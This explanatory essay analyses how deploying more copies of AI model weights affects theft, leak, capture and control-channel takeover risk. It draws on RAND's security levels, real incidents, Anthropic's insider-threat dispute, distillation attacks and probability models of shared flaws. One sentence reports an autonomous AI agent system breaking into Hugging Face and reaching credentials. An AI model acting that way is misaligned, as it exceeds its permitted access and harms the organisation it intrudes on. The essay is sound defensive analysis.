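# How the Number of Deployed Copies Affects the Security of AI Model Weights and Control Channels

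## Model weights, copies and the channels that control them

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file in one guarded data centre or put it on rented servers, in customers' buildings, or in phones, cars and drones. A copy is any stored or running instance from which someone could restore the model. Deployment breadth means the number of copies, places they are kept, parties that hold them, and channels that reach them.

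The number of deployed copies affects security in two distinct ways. Each extra copy adds another place from which the weights could be stolen. It also adds another machine that someone has to update, instruct and perhaps eventually shut down, and an attacker who takes over the channels used to do this doesn't need to steal the weights.

### What the weights are and what they cost

Modern AI models are neural networks: layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before and passes one number on. A unit with inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$ computes

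$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where $f$ is a fixed function, each $w$ sets how strongly one input counts, and $b$ shifts the result. Training means showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and nudging every $w$ and $b$ so that it comes out a little less wrong. All the $w$s and $b$s together are the weights. Using the finished model on new input is inference, and during inference the weights stay fixed.

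RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, estimated that some frontier models (the most capable of their time) took up a terabyte or more and expected them to grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. That much data is hard to move out of a building unnoticed, and RAND counts the size as an advantage for the defender. But two terabytes also fit on a drive the size of a wallet, and a thief does not need to take all of it. Rounding each weight to four bits reduces the two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, and the model still performs decently. Many models consist of partly separate "experts", and for those even a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, which would be 125 gigabytes, or a sixteenth of the original size.

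Creating a model's weights costs far more than running them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In 2024 RAND gave a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) that such a model processes. At that price the training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. These figures are old and somewhat understate the costs for a thief, who must first find machines big enough to hold the model, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

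The thief also gets the benefit of the data, the research and the failed experiments without paying for any of them. To run the model, the thief still needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights. The developer could not enforce its rules on a stolen copy, because whoever runs it can remove the safeguards and no one monitors what they ask it to do.

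### Where copies come to rest

When a company trains a large model, chips fail often, so engineers save the weights at intervals to avoid losing weeks of work. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. The company backs up the important checkpoints, preferably in another building. During post-training, researchers refine the model for particular uses, and they tend to want a copy close at hand. RAND's recommendations for a fairly modest standard of protection allow for "multiple untracked copies" inside a company's network, such as one a researcher has made on a separate server. Under these recommendations, the company should either prevent copies that break its security rules or search for them regularly. Many common tools for debugging a model or studying how it works inside require full access to the weights.

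When the model goes on sale, the company loads it onto inference servers, the machines that answer users, and a popular service needs many of them. A user who reaches the model through a website or a programming interface exchanges text with it, and the weights stay with the operator. Some customers want the model on their own premises, perhaps because their data may not leave the building. The customer then has custody of the copy, meaning physical and administrative control of the machine that holds it. RAND considered five environments: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and on-premises use. Custody is even less certain for a smaller model that runs on a phone or a drone, because the device moves around and may end up with anyone.

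Some companies rely on middlemen to run models for them. One of these, the start-up Fireworks AI, has more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). An outside cloud provider hosted some of Fireworks' machines, and in October 2026 an intruder got into them by breaching that provider. Customers of such a middleman therefore also depend on the security of its cloud provider, a company they may never have heard of.

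Each of these places adds to the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could try to get in: the software on the machine, the passwords of the people who run it, the door of the building, and the supplier who services the equipment. The attack surface keeps changing after launch because developers continue to adjust their models. They have to send each new version of the weights to wherever the model runs, and old versions may remain in backups.

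### Encryption, and why running a model exposes it

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. It works well for weights in storage or in transit. RAND defines five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Even at the lowest level, it recommends encrypting weights in storage and across untrusted networks. At the next level, it recommends keeping the keys in a dedicated management system. A thief who steals an encrypted disk also needs the key to read it, so the key now matters as much as the weights did, and it is far smaller. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and can protect a terabyte of weights.

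Encrypting weights while they are in use is much harder. Inference multiplies inputs by weights billions of times, and multiplying by a scrambled number gives a scrambled answer. Cryptographers have schemes for computing on encrypted data, but they run far slower than ordinary arithmetic. So any machine that runs the model has to hold the weights in readable form somewhere, at least during the calculation. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. This reduces the area where the weights are readable but does not eliminate it.

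An encrypted backup can be stored for years with its key in another city, but an inference server needs the key or the decrypted weights present to run the model. Ten encrypted backups may well be less of a security risk than one running copy on a machine that somebody else controls.

### Firmware, signing keys and the two channels

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a computer and controls its parts. RAND places it "somewhere on the boundary between hardware and software". Because it runs before the operating system and beneath it, an attacker who alters it can undermine the protections above. Every machine of a given make also has the same firmware. RAND's collection of past incidents includes a 2023 report of firmware vulnerabilities in millions of computers. This is an example of a shared flaw, a weakness present in every copy, which an attacker can find once and then exploit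 in all of them.

Firmware, ordinary programs and model weights all need occasional repairs. The update channel delivers new versions to the copies already in use. The operator uses the command channel to direct those copies, limit what they may do, or switch them off. The two channels may share a network connection or be separate. Both pose the same problem for a remote machine, because nobody is there to confirm that a message is genuine.

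The usual solution is a digital signature. The operator's computer reduces the update to a short fingerprint and combines it with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a signature that is sent with the update. Each device recomputes the fingerprint and uses a matching public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if even one character of the update has changed. The public key can only verify signatures, so an adversary who takes a device apart and finds it still can't sign updates. This protection is especially useful when there are thousands of devices. In a cheaper design, every device carries the same secret password for commands, so an adversary who opens one device has the password for all of them.

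A valid signature proves only that someone with the signing key approved the message, not who that person was or whether the update is any good. In 2023, Chinese spies used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that let users into their email, a case also included in RAND's collection. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but an error in how Microsoft checked the passes let the forgeries open business email too. A signature scheme therefore depends on the code that checks signatures as well as on the secrecy of the key.

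### Theft, leak, capture and takeover

Theft of model weights means copying them without permission. The original usually stays in place, so the theft is easy to miss. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. The breaches at Fireworks have since come close to being one, and may be one. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) recounts that the company first found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on October 6, 2026, and initially reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' models. A month later, it revised this to say that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted by Claims Journal. Because the models were described as incomplete, it is unclear whether anyone could run them. They were also customers' models on a hosting service, not a leading laboratory's most valuable models.

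In a leak, someone who has the weights legitimately releases them, so better protection against break-ins would not prevent it. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it in early 2023, and the weights appeared on a public forum within about a week. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024.

Capture means that an adversary gains physical possession of a device that holds a copy. For example, if a drone carrying a navigation model comes down intact behind enemy lines, the enemy can examine it in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Data centres can also be raided. RAND's examples of physical attack include a 2007 news report of masked thieves storming a shared server facility in Chicago, and the headline indicates that this had happened before.

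Takeover differs from the other threats because the adversary gains the power to change or direct a running system, and the weights may never move. One consequence of the Fireworks breach resembles this. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, explains that the stolen "secrets" were pieces of information that give people or programs access. The security engineer David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, relays an account from Cursor, a maker of coding software. In that account, a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents, those records contained further credentials, and the intrusion ended with a tampered extension in the cache of Cursor's marketplace, where users get add-ons. The intruder had reached a place from which software goes out to other people's machines, without needing a model's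 weights.

### Keeping a secret and keeping control

In security engineering, confidentiality means keeping a secret, and integrity means keeping a system as its owner intended, which here means keeping control of it. Theft and leaks are failures of confidentiality, while takeover is a failure of integrity. Capture of a device threatens both, because the captor can try to read the weights out of it and can also study it for flaws that other copies share. Having a model's weights to experiment on makes flaws easier to find, even in other models. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use openly available models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

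The number of deployed copies affects the security of model weights and control channels differently. Every copy contains the same weights, so the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. If that copy is stolen, nothing the owner does to the other copies can make the weights secret again.

An attacker who tampers with one server controls only that server, and the owner can repair it by comparing it with a clean one. RAND recommends a similar check for software that protects the weights, in which the operator frequently compares the versions in use with a read-only reference version, or "gold image". Spare copies help here because the owner can restore from them. A local loss of control spreads to the other copies only through something they share, such as an update channel, a command channel, a signing key or a flaw. The integrity of ten thousand devices may therefore be at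 greater risk under one key than under a hundred, although the secret inside them is equally exposed either way.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Those weights are no longer confidential, and RAND notes that securing particular copies of them has no value. The channels still matter because people who download a model need to know that they are getting the real one. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models. If the intruder had altered a model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have installed the altered version.

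Published models are also hard to repair. The developer can issue a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. A company that uses a published model in a fleet of delivery robots still has to update and command the robots, and the channels it uses to do so need as much protection as if the weights were secret.

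## What counts as a copy, and who holds it

The number of copies alone is a poor guide to a model's security. A thief has many more ways to reach a thousand copies in a thousand strangers' cars than a thousand copies in one guarded hall. Deployment breadth therefore has four counts: copies, sites, holders and channels.

A site is a place with its own doors and staff, so an intruder who gets into one site still has to get into the next. A holder is a party with custody of at least one copy. Two channels that accept the same signing key count as one, because whoever has the key can use both.

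The invented arrangements below all have a thousand copies. They leave out the developer's own master copy.

| Arrangement | Copies | Sites | Holders | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer runs 1,000 servers in its own hall | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A developer rents 1,000 servers from three cloud companies, in 20 buildings | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 customers each run one server and take updates from the developer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
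| 1,000 customers each run one server and maintain it themselves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The rented servers have four holders because the developer and the cloud company share custody of a rented machine. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual division, in which the developer controls the software that runs the model and the cloud company owns the servers, the connections between the chips and the network around them. Both count as holders because either may be able to get at the weights.

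### Borderline cases

Frontier models are usually too large for a single chip. If a model takes up two terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the operator needs at least ten chips, each with about a tenth of the weights. Together the ten chips hold one copy, since nobody could restore the model from any one of them. But the chips must exchange data as they work, and Jain and colleagues point out that the cables and switches between them belong to the cloud company and may carry other customers' traffic. A split copy therefore has more weak points than a copy in a single box. RAND thinks a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous, so part of a copy can need as much protection as the whole.

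If a thousand servers in one hall each store the whole model, there are a thousand copies at one site with one holder. The thousandth server gives a thief little extra opportunity because it has the same doors, staff and software as the others. But with more servers, it is more likely that one is an exception, such as a server that somebody set up for a test and left with a weak password.

A forgotten backup counts as a copy, and it may be the worst one to have. RAND lists 38 ways attackers could steal weights, most of which they had already used against some target. One is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which RAND groups with misconfigured systems and weaker login routes as ways to bypass the main security system. An intruder who finds the weights on an old disk doesn't have to defeat the protection around the servers in use. Because copies can be forgotten, a company's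 inventory gives only a minimum count. An encrypted backup stops being a copy once its key is gone, but someone has to be sure that the key no longer exists anywhere.

Developers also have to keep track of old models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed 19 of its Claude models, from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and noted that some of the older models it still offered needed the same level of protection as its best.

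Compression makes it harder to say what counts as a copy. Rounding every weight to four bits discards information, so nobody could restore the original from the result, but the rounded model still performs decently and would be useful to a thief. It is therefore more useful to count a file as a copy if someone made it from the model's weights and whoever has it gets most of the model's ability without training a new model. This definition includes compressed versions, as well as fine-tuned versions, whose weights someone has adjusted with a little more training for a particular use.

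Two products can also be copies of the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document. Fable 5 came with more classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 was open only to invited users. A thief who took the weights from a Fable 5 server would also have Mythos 5's weights, without Fable 5's classifiers. For the purposes of theft, every copy of either product therefore counts as a copy of the restricted model.

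A smaller model trained on a larger model's answers does not count as a copy, because its weights are different and were not made from the larger model's weights. It can still acquire much of the larger model's ability, so developers treat this kind of imitation as a threat too.

### The five environments by the four counts

RAND's five environments come out very differently on the four counts.

During training, the weights keep changing and, as Jain and colleagues note, stay in a small number of tightly managed clusters. This keeps the number of sites and holders low, although saved checkpoints accumulate. In research, the developer is still the main holder, but researchers' own untracked copies make the total hard to know.

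A model used internally, by the company's own staff, needs far fewer running copies than one offered to the public. A company's strongest model may never go beyond internal use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one such model, Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole it. The model most worth stealing may therefore be one of the least widely deployed.

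To serve a model to the public, developers copy the finished weights onto rented machines in many places. The weights then stay in the chips' memory for long periods, unchanged through millions of requests. Jain and colleagues regard this stability as a separate risk, because an intruder who gets only partial data one day can come back and collect more from the same weights.

When a model runs on customers' premises, each sale can add a site and another party that holds a copy. The developer no longer controls the building or chooses the staff, and may not be able to see what happens on the machine. The same is true of models on phones, to a greater degree.

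### Who holds closed weights in 2026

A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights, though copies may still be held on other companies' hardware. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it offered its main models directly and through three cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, and that it used some other models only internally. Jain and colleagues name OpenAI and Mistral alongside Anthropic as developers that give up physical control of the hardware when they serve their models from rented machines.

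Anthropic expects protection to become harder. According to ai.rud.is's account of the company's August 2026 assessment, the attack surface grows whenever new computing power comes online, because providers differ in how mature their security is. A developer that is short of chips can't always choose the provider with the best security.

Government networks also hold some of the weights. Anthropic adapts some of its models for national-security work under the name Claude Gov and runs them in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from inside an accredited network. These restrictions keep most outsiders away from the copies, but they also reduce what Anthropic can see. The company noted that it did not monitor how people used these models.

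Anthropic's inventory lists none of its main models as running in a customer's own building, but other developers offer this. Google, for example, sells a version of its cloud that runs Gemini on hardware in the customer's data centre.

It is harder to establish how many copies are abroad. Amazon and Google offer Claude in many regions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from this in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the weights must be in a large number of those companies' data centres. This is plausible but not certain, since a cloud company can take a request in one region and answer it from another.

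A copy abroad is within the physical reach of another government. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND also cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state secretly trying to steal weights, and that organisations in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically would find it significantly harder to protect them. A foreign company's copy in such a country is presumably also harder to protect, because the local service can go to the building instead of hacking in remotely.

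### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Habryka made his inference during a public dispute with Anthropic about the scope of its security promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, applied a standard called ASL-3 to models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The company promised to make these models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

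The attackers Anthropic said it had in mind included activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees" and state programmes that do not target the company specifically. It excluded states that do target it specifically, about ten other organisations with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

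Anthropic introduced the exception for sophisticated insiders on May 14, 2025, about a week before it announced its first ASL-3 protections. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought they were more likely to get one by jailbreaking than by theft. It thought the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

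Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka argued that it was probably breaking that promise as written. He saw no reason to exclude any teams that Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which own the data centres, might have. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the team could get virtually unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights. It is extremely difficult to protect a machine from someone with that access, so on this argument a model's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them.

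He thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised to do, but he didn't call the arrangement reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that he thought Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy. He read "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a broad definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job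 was to steal from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft at the current level of AI.

Habryka had assumed that the exception covered 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He then narrowed his position, saying that Anthropic had promised to withstand attacks from cloud staff who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was meeting this promise, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. Habryka still thought this unlikely.

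The policy's wording favors Habryka's reading. Anthropic's list of attackers includes "internal employees", and its explanation of the new exception mentions only employees. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer. But when Anthropic repeated the exception in its February 2026 risk report, it again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems, without stating whose staff it meant.

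After Karnofsky's clarification, the wording matters much less, and the remaining disagreement is a factual one about whether someone in a cloud company's data centre could get the weights off a machine without authorisation. Anthropic has an understandable reason not to publish the details that would settle it, so outsiders have to take its word. Anthropic can tighten its own hiring and supervision, but every cloud it adds brings in people it did not hire and, as Jain and colleagues observe of such operators in general, cannot audit.

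### LLaMA, Miqu and the record of theft

Two well-known losses of model weights began with people the developer had chosen to trust. When Meta gave LLaMA to researchers, every successful applicant held a complete copy on a machine Meta did not control. Meta could check who the applicants were, but it had no practical way to stop one from passing on the files.

The other loss came through a customer. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and people who tried it thought it came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was one of his company's older models and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked file was a compressed version, so a count of only exact copies of the weights would not have included it.

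In both cases, the developer lost custody before the secret leaked. Fewer holders would have helped, as would copying limits they could not bypass.

RAND cites news reports of these two leaks for its statement that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly. This is compatible with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, because LLaMA and Miqu were leaks and not thefts. But the result for the developer is much the same, and a reader who hears only that there are no known thefts of a frontier model's weights could think weights are more secure than they are.

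The closest thing to a confirmed theft since December 2025 is the October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, where intruders reached customers' incomplete models. In another 2026 incident, outsiders could query a frontier model but did not obtain its weights. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. Without a copy of the weights, the contractors could not use the models once the key stopped working.

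The lack of confirmed thefts is probably not very reassuring, at least where states are concerned. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A victim that discovers a theft may also keep quiet. Anthropic does not claim that it can stop the most capable states, and it thinks that no other frontier developer can either. The public record is better evidence about ordinary criminals, who would be more likely to sell or publish what they took.

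### Taking ability without taking a copy

In distillation, an imitator trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability, but its weights never leave the developer's servers, and the imitator could not reconstruct them from the new model. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover the original model. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain in 2024.

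In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from the American model families Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one of these cases, a distillation case, involved the company's strongest classes of models, Fable and Mythos.

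Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic reserves the term "distillation attack" for the systematic, unauthorised collection of a model's output to train another model, by someone evading controls such as regional restrictions. thezvi quotes this definition from the August 2026 risk report. To count an attack as successful, Anthropic looks for roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the imitator's model on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology.

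Someone who imitates a model by training on its answers gets less than someone who steals its weights. A thief has the whole model at once and needs only computing power to run it. An imitator needs a reasonably good model to start from and has to pay to train it further, and that training captures only what came up in the questions put to the original. But the new model may have picked up dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and the original developer has no control over it.

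Because a model's answers can pass on its abilities, developers try to make them less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It also has a smaller model paraphrase some of what the main model writes between the steps of a task. To test these measures, the company trained other models on real transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the measures clearly reduced the benefit to an imitator in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

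The number of copies has little effect on distillation, because an imitator gets the same answers from one server as from a thousand. Distillation depends more on how many people can query the model and whether the developer can recognise a suspicious pattern across their accounts. A customer who runs the model on a private network could collect as many answers as it liked without the developer noticing.

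In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic expected stealing model weights to become more attractive relative to distillation as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models' answers harder to learn from. A developer that succeeds in blocking distillation may therefore need to protect each of its copies better.

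## How the chance of theft changes with the number of copies

The simplest argument that wider deployment makes theft more likely has three premises:

1. An attacker can try to steal any copy, and each copy has the same chance, $p$, of falling in a given year.
2. The attempts are independent, so what happens to one copy has no bearing on what happens to another.
3. One success is enough, because whoever has one copy has the secret.

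A copy survives the year with chance $1 - p$. Independent chances multiply, so all $N$ copies survive with chance $(1-p)^N$, and the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, ten copies give a yearly risk of 1%, a thousand give 63%, and 10,000 give more than 99.99%. While the total risk is small, it is close to $pN$, so ten times as many copies carry about ten times the risk. Years have the same effect as copies, so a hundred copies deployed for ten years carry the same risk as a thousand deployed for one. An owner who wants to hold the yearly risk at 1% must reduce $p$ to about one in 100,000 for a thousand copies, and one in 100 million for a million.

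These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured real ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts from which to estimate them. A record without thefts puts only a loose upper limit on $p$. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event hasn't happened in $n$ trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about $3/n$. If a developer ran 10,000 copies for a year and could be sure that none had been stolen, it could put $p$ below about 0.03%. But if $p$ were 0.03%, running the same 10,000 copies for another year would still carry a 95% chance of at least one theft.

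Real copies also differ, so each has its own $p$, and the chance that none is stolen is the product of their separate chances of not being stolen. With a thousand servers at one in a million each and one forgotten test machine at 5%, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 5.1%. Finding and wiping the test machine reduces this to 0.1%, while shutting down all thousand servers reduces it only to 5%.

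### Shared flaws and class breaks

The premise most likely to be wrong is that each copy's risk of theft is independent of the others'. Copies of a model usually run the same software on the same kind of chip, often behind the same login system, so they are likely to share flaws. In *Class Breaks* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier uses that term for a flaw that opens a whole class of systems, and gives hotel locks as an example. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a flaw in the design of an electronic lock can let an attacker make a card that opens every room. He compares this to the difference insurers see between burglaries and fires, which strike a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, and floods, which strike all of them or none.

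The formula needs a second term for the flood. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody finds and uses a shared flaw during the year. If that happens, the weights are gone however many copies there are. If it doesn't, which has chance $1 - q$, the copies still face their separate risks. The total is

$$q + (1 - q)\left(1 - (1 - p)^N\right)$$

If $q$ is 2% and $p$ is one in a million, the risk of theft is 2% with one copy, 2.1% with a thousand, and 64% with a million. The table compares these risks with those for copies that are each a thousand times easier to steal.

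| Copies | $q$ = 2%, $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000 | $q$ = 2%, $p$ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 64% | over 99.9% |

The number of copies starts to matter when $pN$ is about as large as $q$. That takes 20,000 copies if $p$ is one in a million, but only 20 if $p$ is one in a thousand. Adding identical servers to a well-guarded hall therefore does little to the chance of theft, and an owner worried about theft would do better to look for the shared flaw. But copies that leave the owner's custody each have their own holder, point of entry and chance of loss or physical capture, so $p$ and $N$ tend to rise together.

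A year without a theft provides even less evidence about $q$ than about $p$. If 10,000 identical copies go a year without a theft, that gives 10,000 observations of $p$ but only one of $q$, because all the copies shared the same risk from the same flaw. By the rule of three, it would take 150 such years to show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 2%.

Schneier adds that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defences, and that they look for class breaks and use each one until somebody fixes it. So $q$ depends partly on how much a flaw is worth to attackers. A thief gets the same file whether there are ten copies or ten million, but someone attempting a takeover gains more with every device the flaw would open, so a wide deployment may attract more effort.

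### Weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a related problem. He compared shared goods that depend on everyone's total effort with those that depend on the largest or smallest single effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this distinction to computer security. It illustrates the smallest-effort case, called "weakest link", with a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point.

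In Varian's model, each party decides how much effort to make by weighing the cost against what it would lose if the system failed. Nobody gains from making more effort than the party that makes the least, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. A customer who runs a developer's model on its own premises fits this description fairly well, because the customer pays for the security while most of the loss from a theft falls on the developer. If the parties' costs vary, adding more parties makes the system less reliable, since the worst of a thousand customers is usually worse than the worst of ten. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of care, under which a party that falls short pays for the others' losses.

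When the parties are all identical, however, Varian finds that their number makes no difference, just as a wall with a thousand equally high stretches is as high as a wall with one. The simple argument, in which a thousand equally guarded copies are far riskier than one, differs only in how it treats chance. It gives each copy a separate chance of failure, while Varian's model has a single chance of failure that depends on the lowest effort. In the formula with a shared flaw, $q$ corresponds to the single chance and $p$ to the separate chance at each copy.

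*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on the popular saying, argues that security doesn't resemble a chain, because properly designed systems are over-engineered, as planes and bridges are, so that one failure doesn't bring them down. This is true of the defences around a single copy. If a thief has to get through three independent layers, each of which fails one time in ten, then $p$ is one in a thousand. But the layers around one copy don't protect the others, so a thief only has to beat every layer at one copy, and can choose which.

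### Monoculture, and why a secret differs from a service

The best-known argument about shared flaws concerned Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture, like a country planting a single crop, and warned that one attack could spread through most of the world's computers. They argued that spare machines protect well against random breakdowns but not against an attack that also works on the spares, and they wanted society to use more than one kind of system. A trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case published the report, but the technical argument doesn't depend on who published it.

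Running copies on different kinds of software makes it harder to take over the whole fleet but easier to steal the weights. Suppose a developer splits its fleet among ten kinds of software, each with an independent 2% chance of a fatal flaw in a given year. Taking over the whole fleet would then require flaws in all ten at once, which is extremely unlikely. But a flaw in any one of them is enough to steal the weights, and the chance of at least one flaw is 18%, up from 2% when all the copies ran the same software. Splitting an update channel similarly limits how far one compromise can spread but gives the attacker more channels to try.

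Schneier signed the 2003 report but later found three faults in its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argues that machines running the same software still differ in ways that affect an attack. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because the rest had different firewalls, settings or patches. This variation is reassuring for anyone who wants to keep a service running, but much less so for the owner of a secret. If a flaw works on only one in a hundred of a million devices, a thief who needs a single copy of the weights can still take it from any of 10,000 devices.

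His other two objections apply fully to weights. The first is that diversity requires money and skill, and one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two maintained by less expert staff. The second is that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components, which is where the 18% comes from.

Computer scientists had already met this problem in replicated services, where several servers do the same work and compare answers so that a few corrupted ones can't change the result. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) noted that adding servers, or making them more varied, protects the service but raises the chance that at least one has an exploitable bug, and one such server is enough to endanger a secret.

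The usual designs need four servers to tolerate one corrupted server. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of corrupting each server, the chance of corrupting two or more, which could corrupt the service's answers, is 0.06%. That is about 17 times lower than the 1% chance with a single server. But the chance of getting into at least one server and reading the secret it holds roughly quadruples, from 1% to 3.9%.

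Yin and colleagues proposed a partial solution in which filtering machines sit between the servers and the users. The filters pass on only the answers that enough servers agree on, so a corrupted server can't leak secrets in its replies. This could help inside a data centre, where the owner controls every route out, but it doesn't protect against a thief who carries a server away.

### Does p stay the same as copies multiply?

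$p$ probably changes with the number of copies, although the calculations so far treat it as fixed. A company with a fixed security budget has less to spend on each copy as it deploys more of them. If $p$ rose in proportion to $N$, the total chance of theft would at first rise with the square of $N$. It would be 0.01% for ten copies with a $p$ of 1 in 100,000, 1% for a hundred copies at 1 in 10,000, and 63% for a thousand copies at 1 in 1,000.

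Geer and colleagues thought something like this was happening to the internet. Trained specialists looked after expensive equipment at the core, while nearly all the growth came from ordinary people's machines at the edges. They wrote that a society can concentrate its defences around a unique, valuable target, but not around everybody's desktop. Schneier makes a similar point by quoting Mark Twain's advice to "put all your eggs in one basket, and then guard that basket!"

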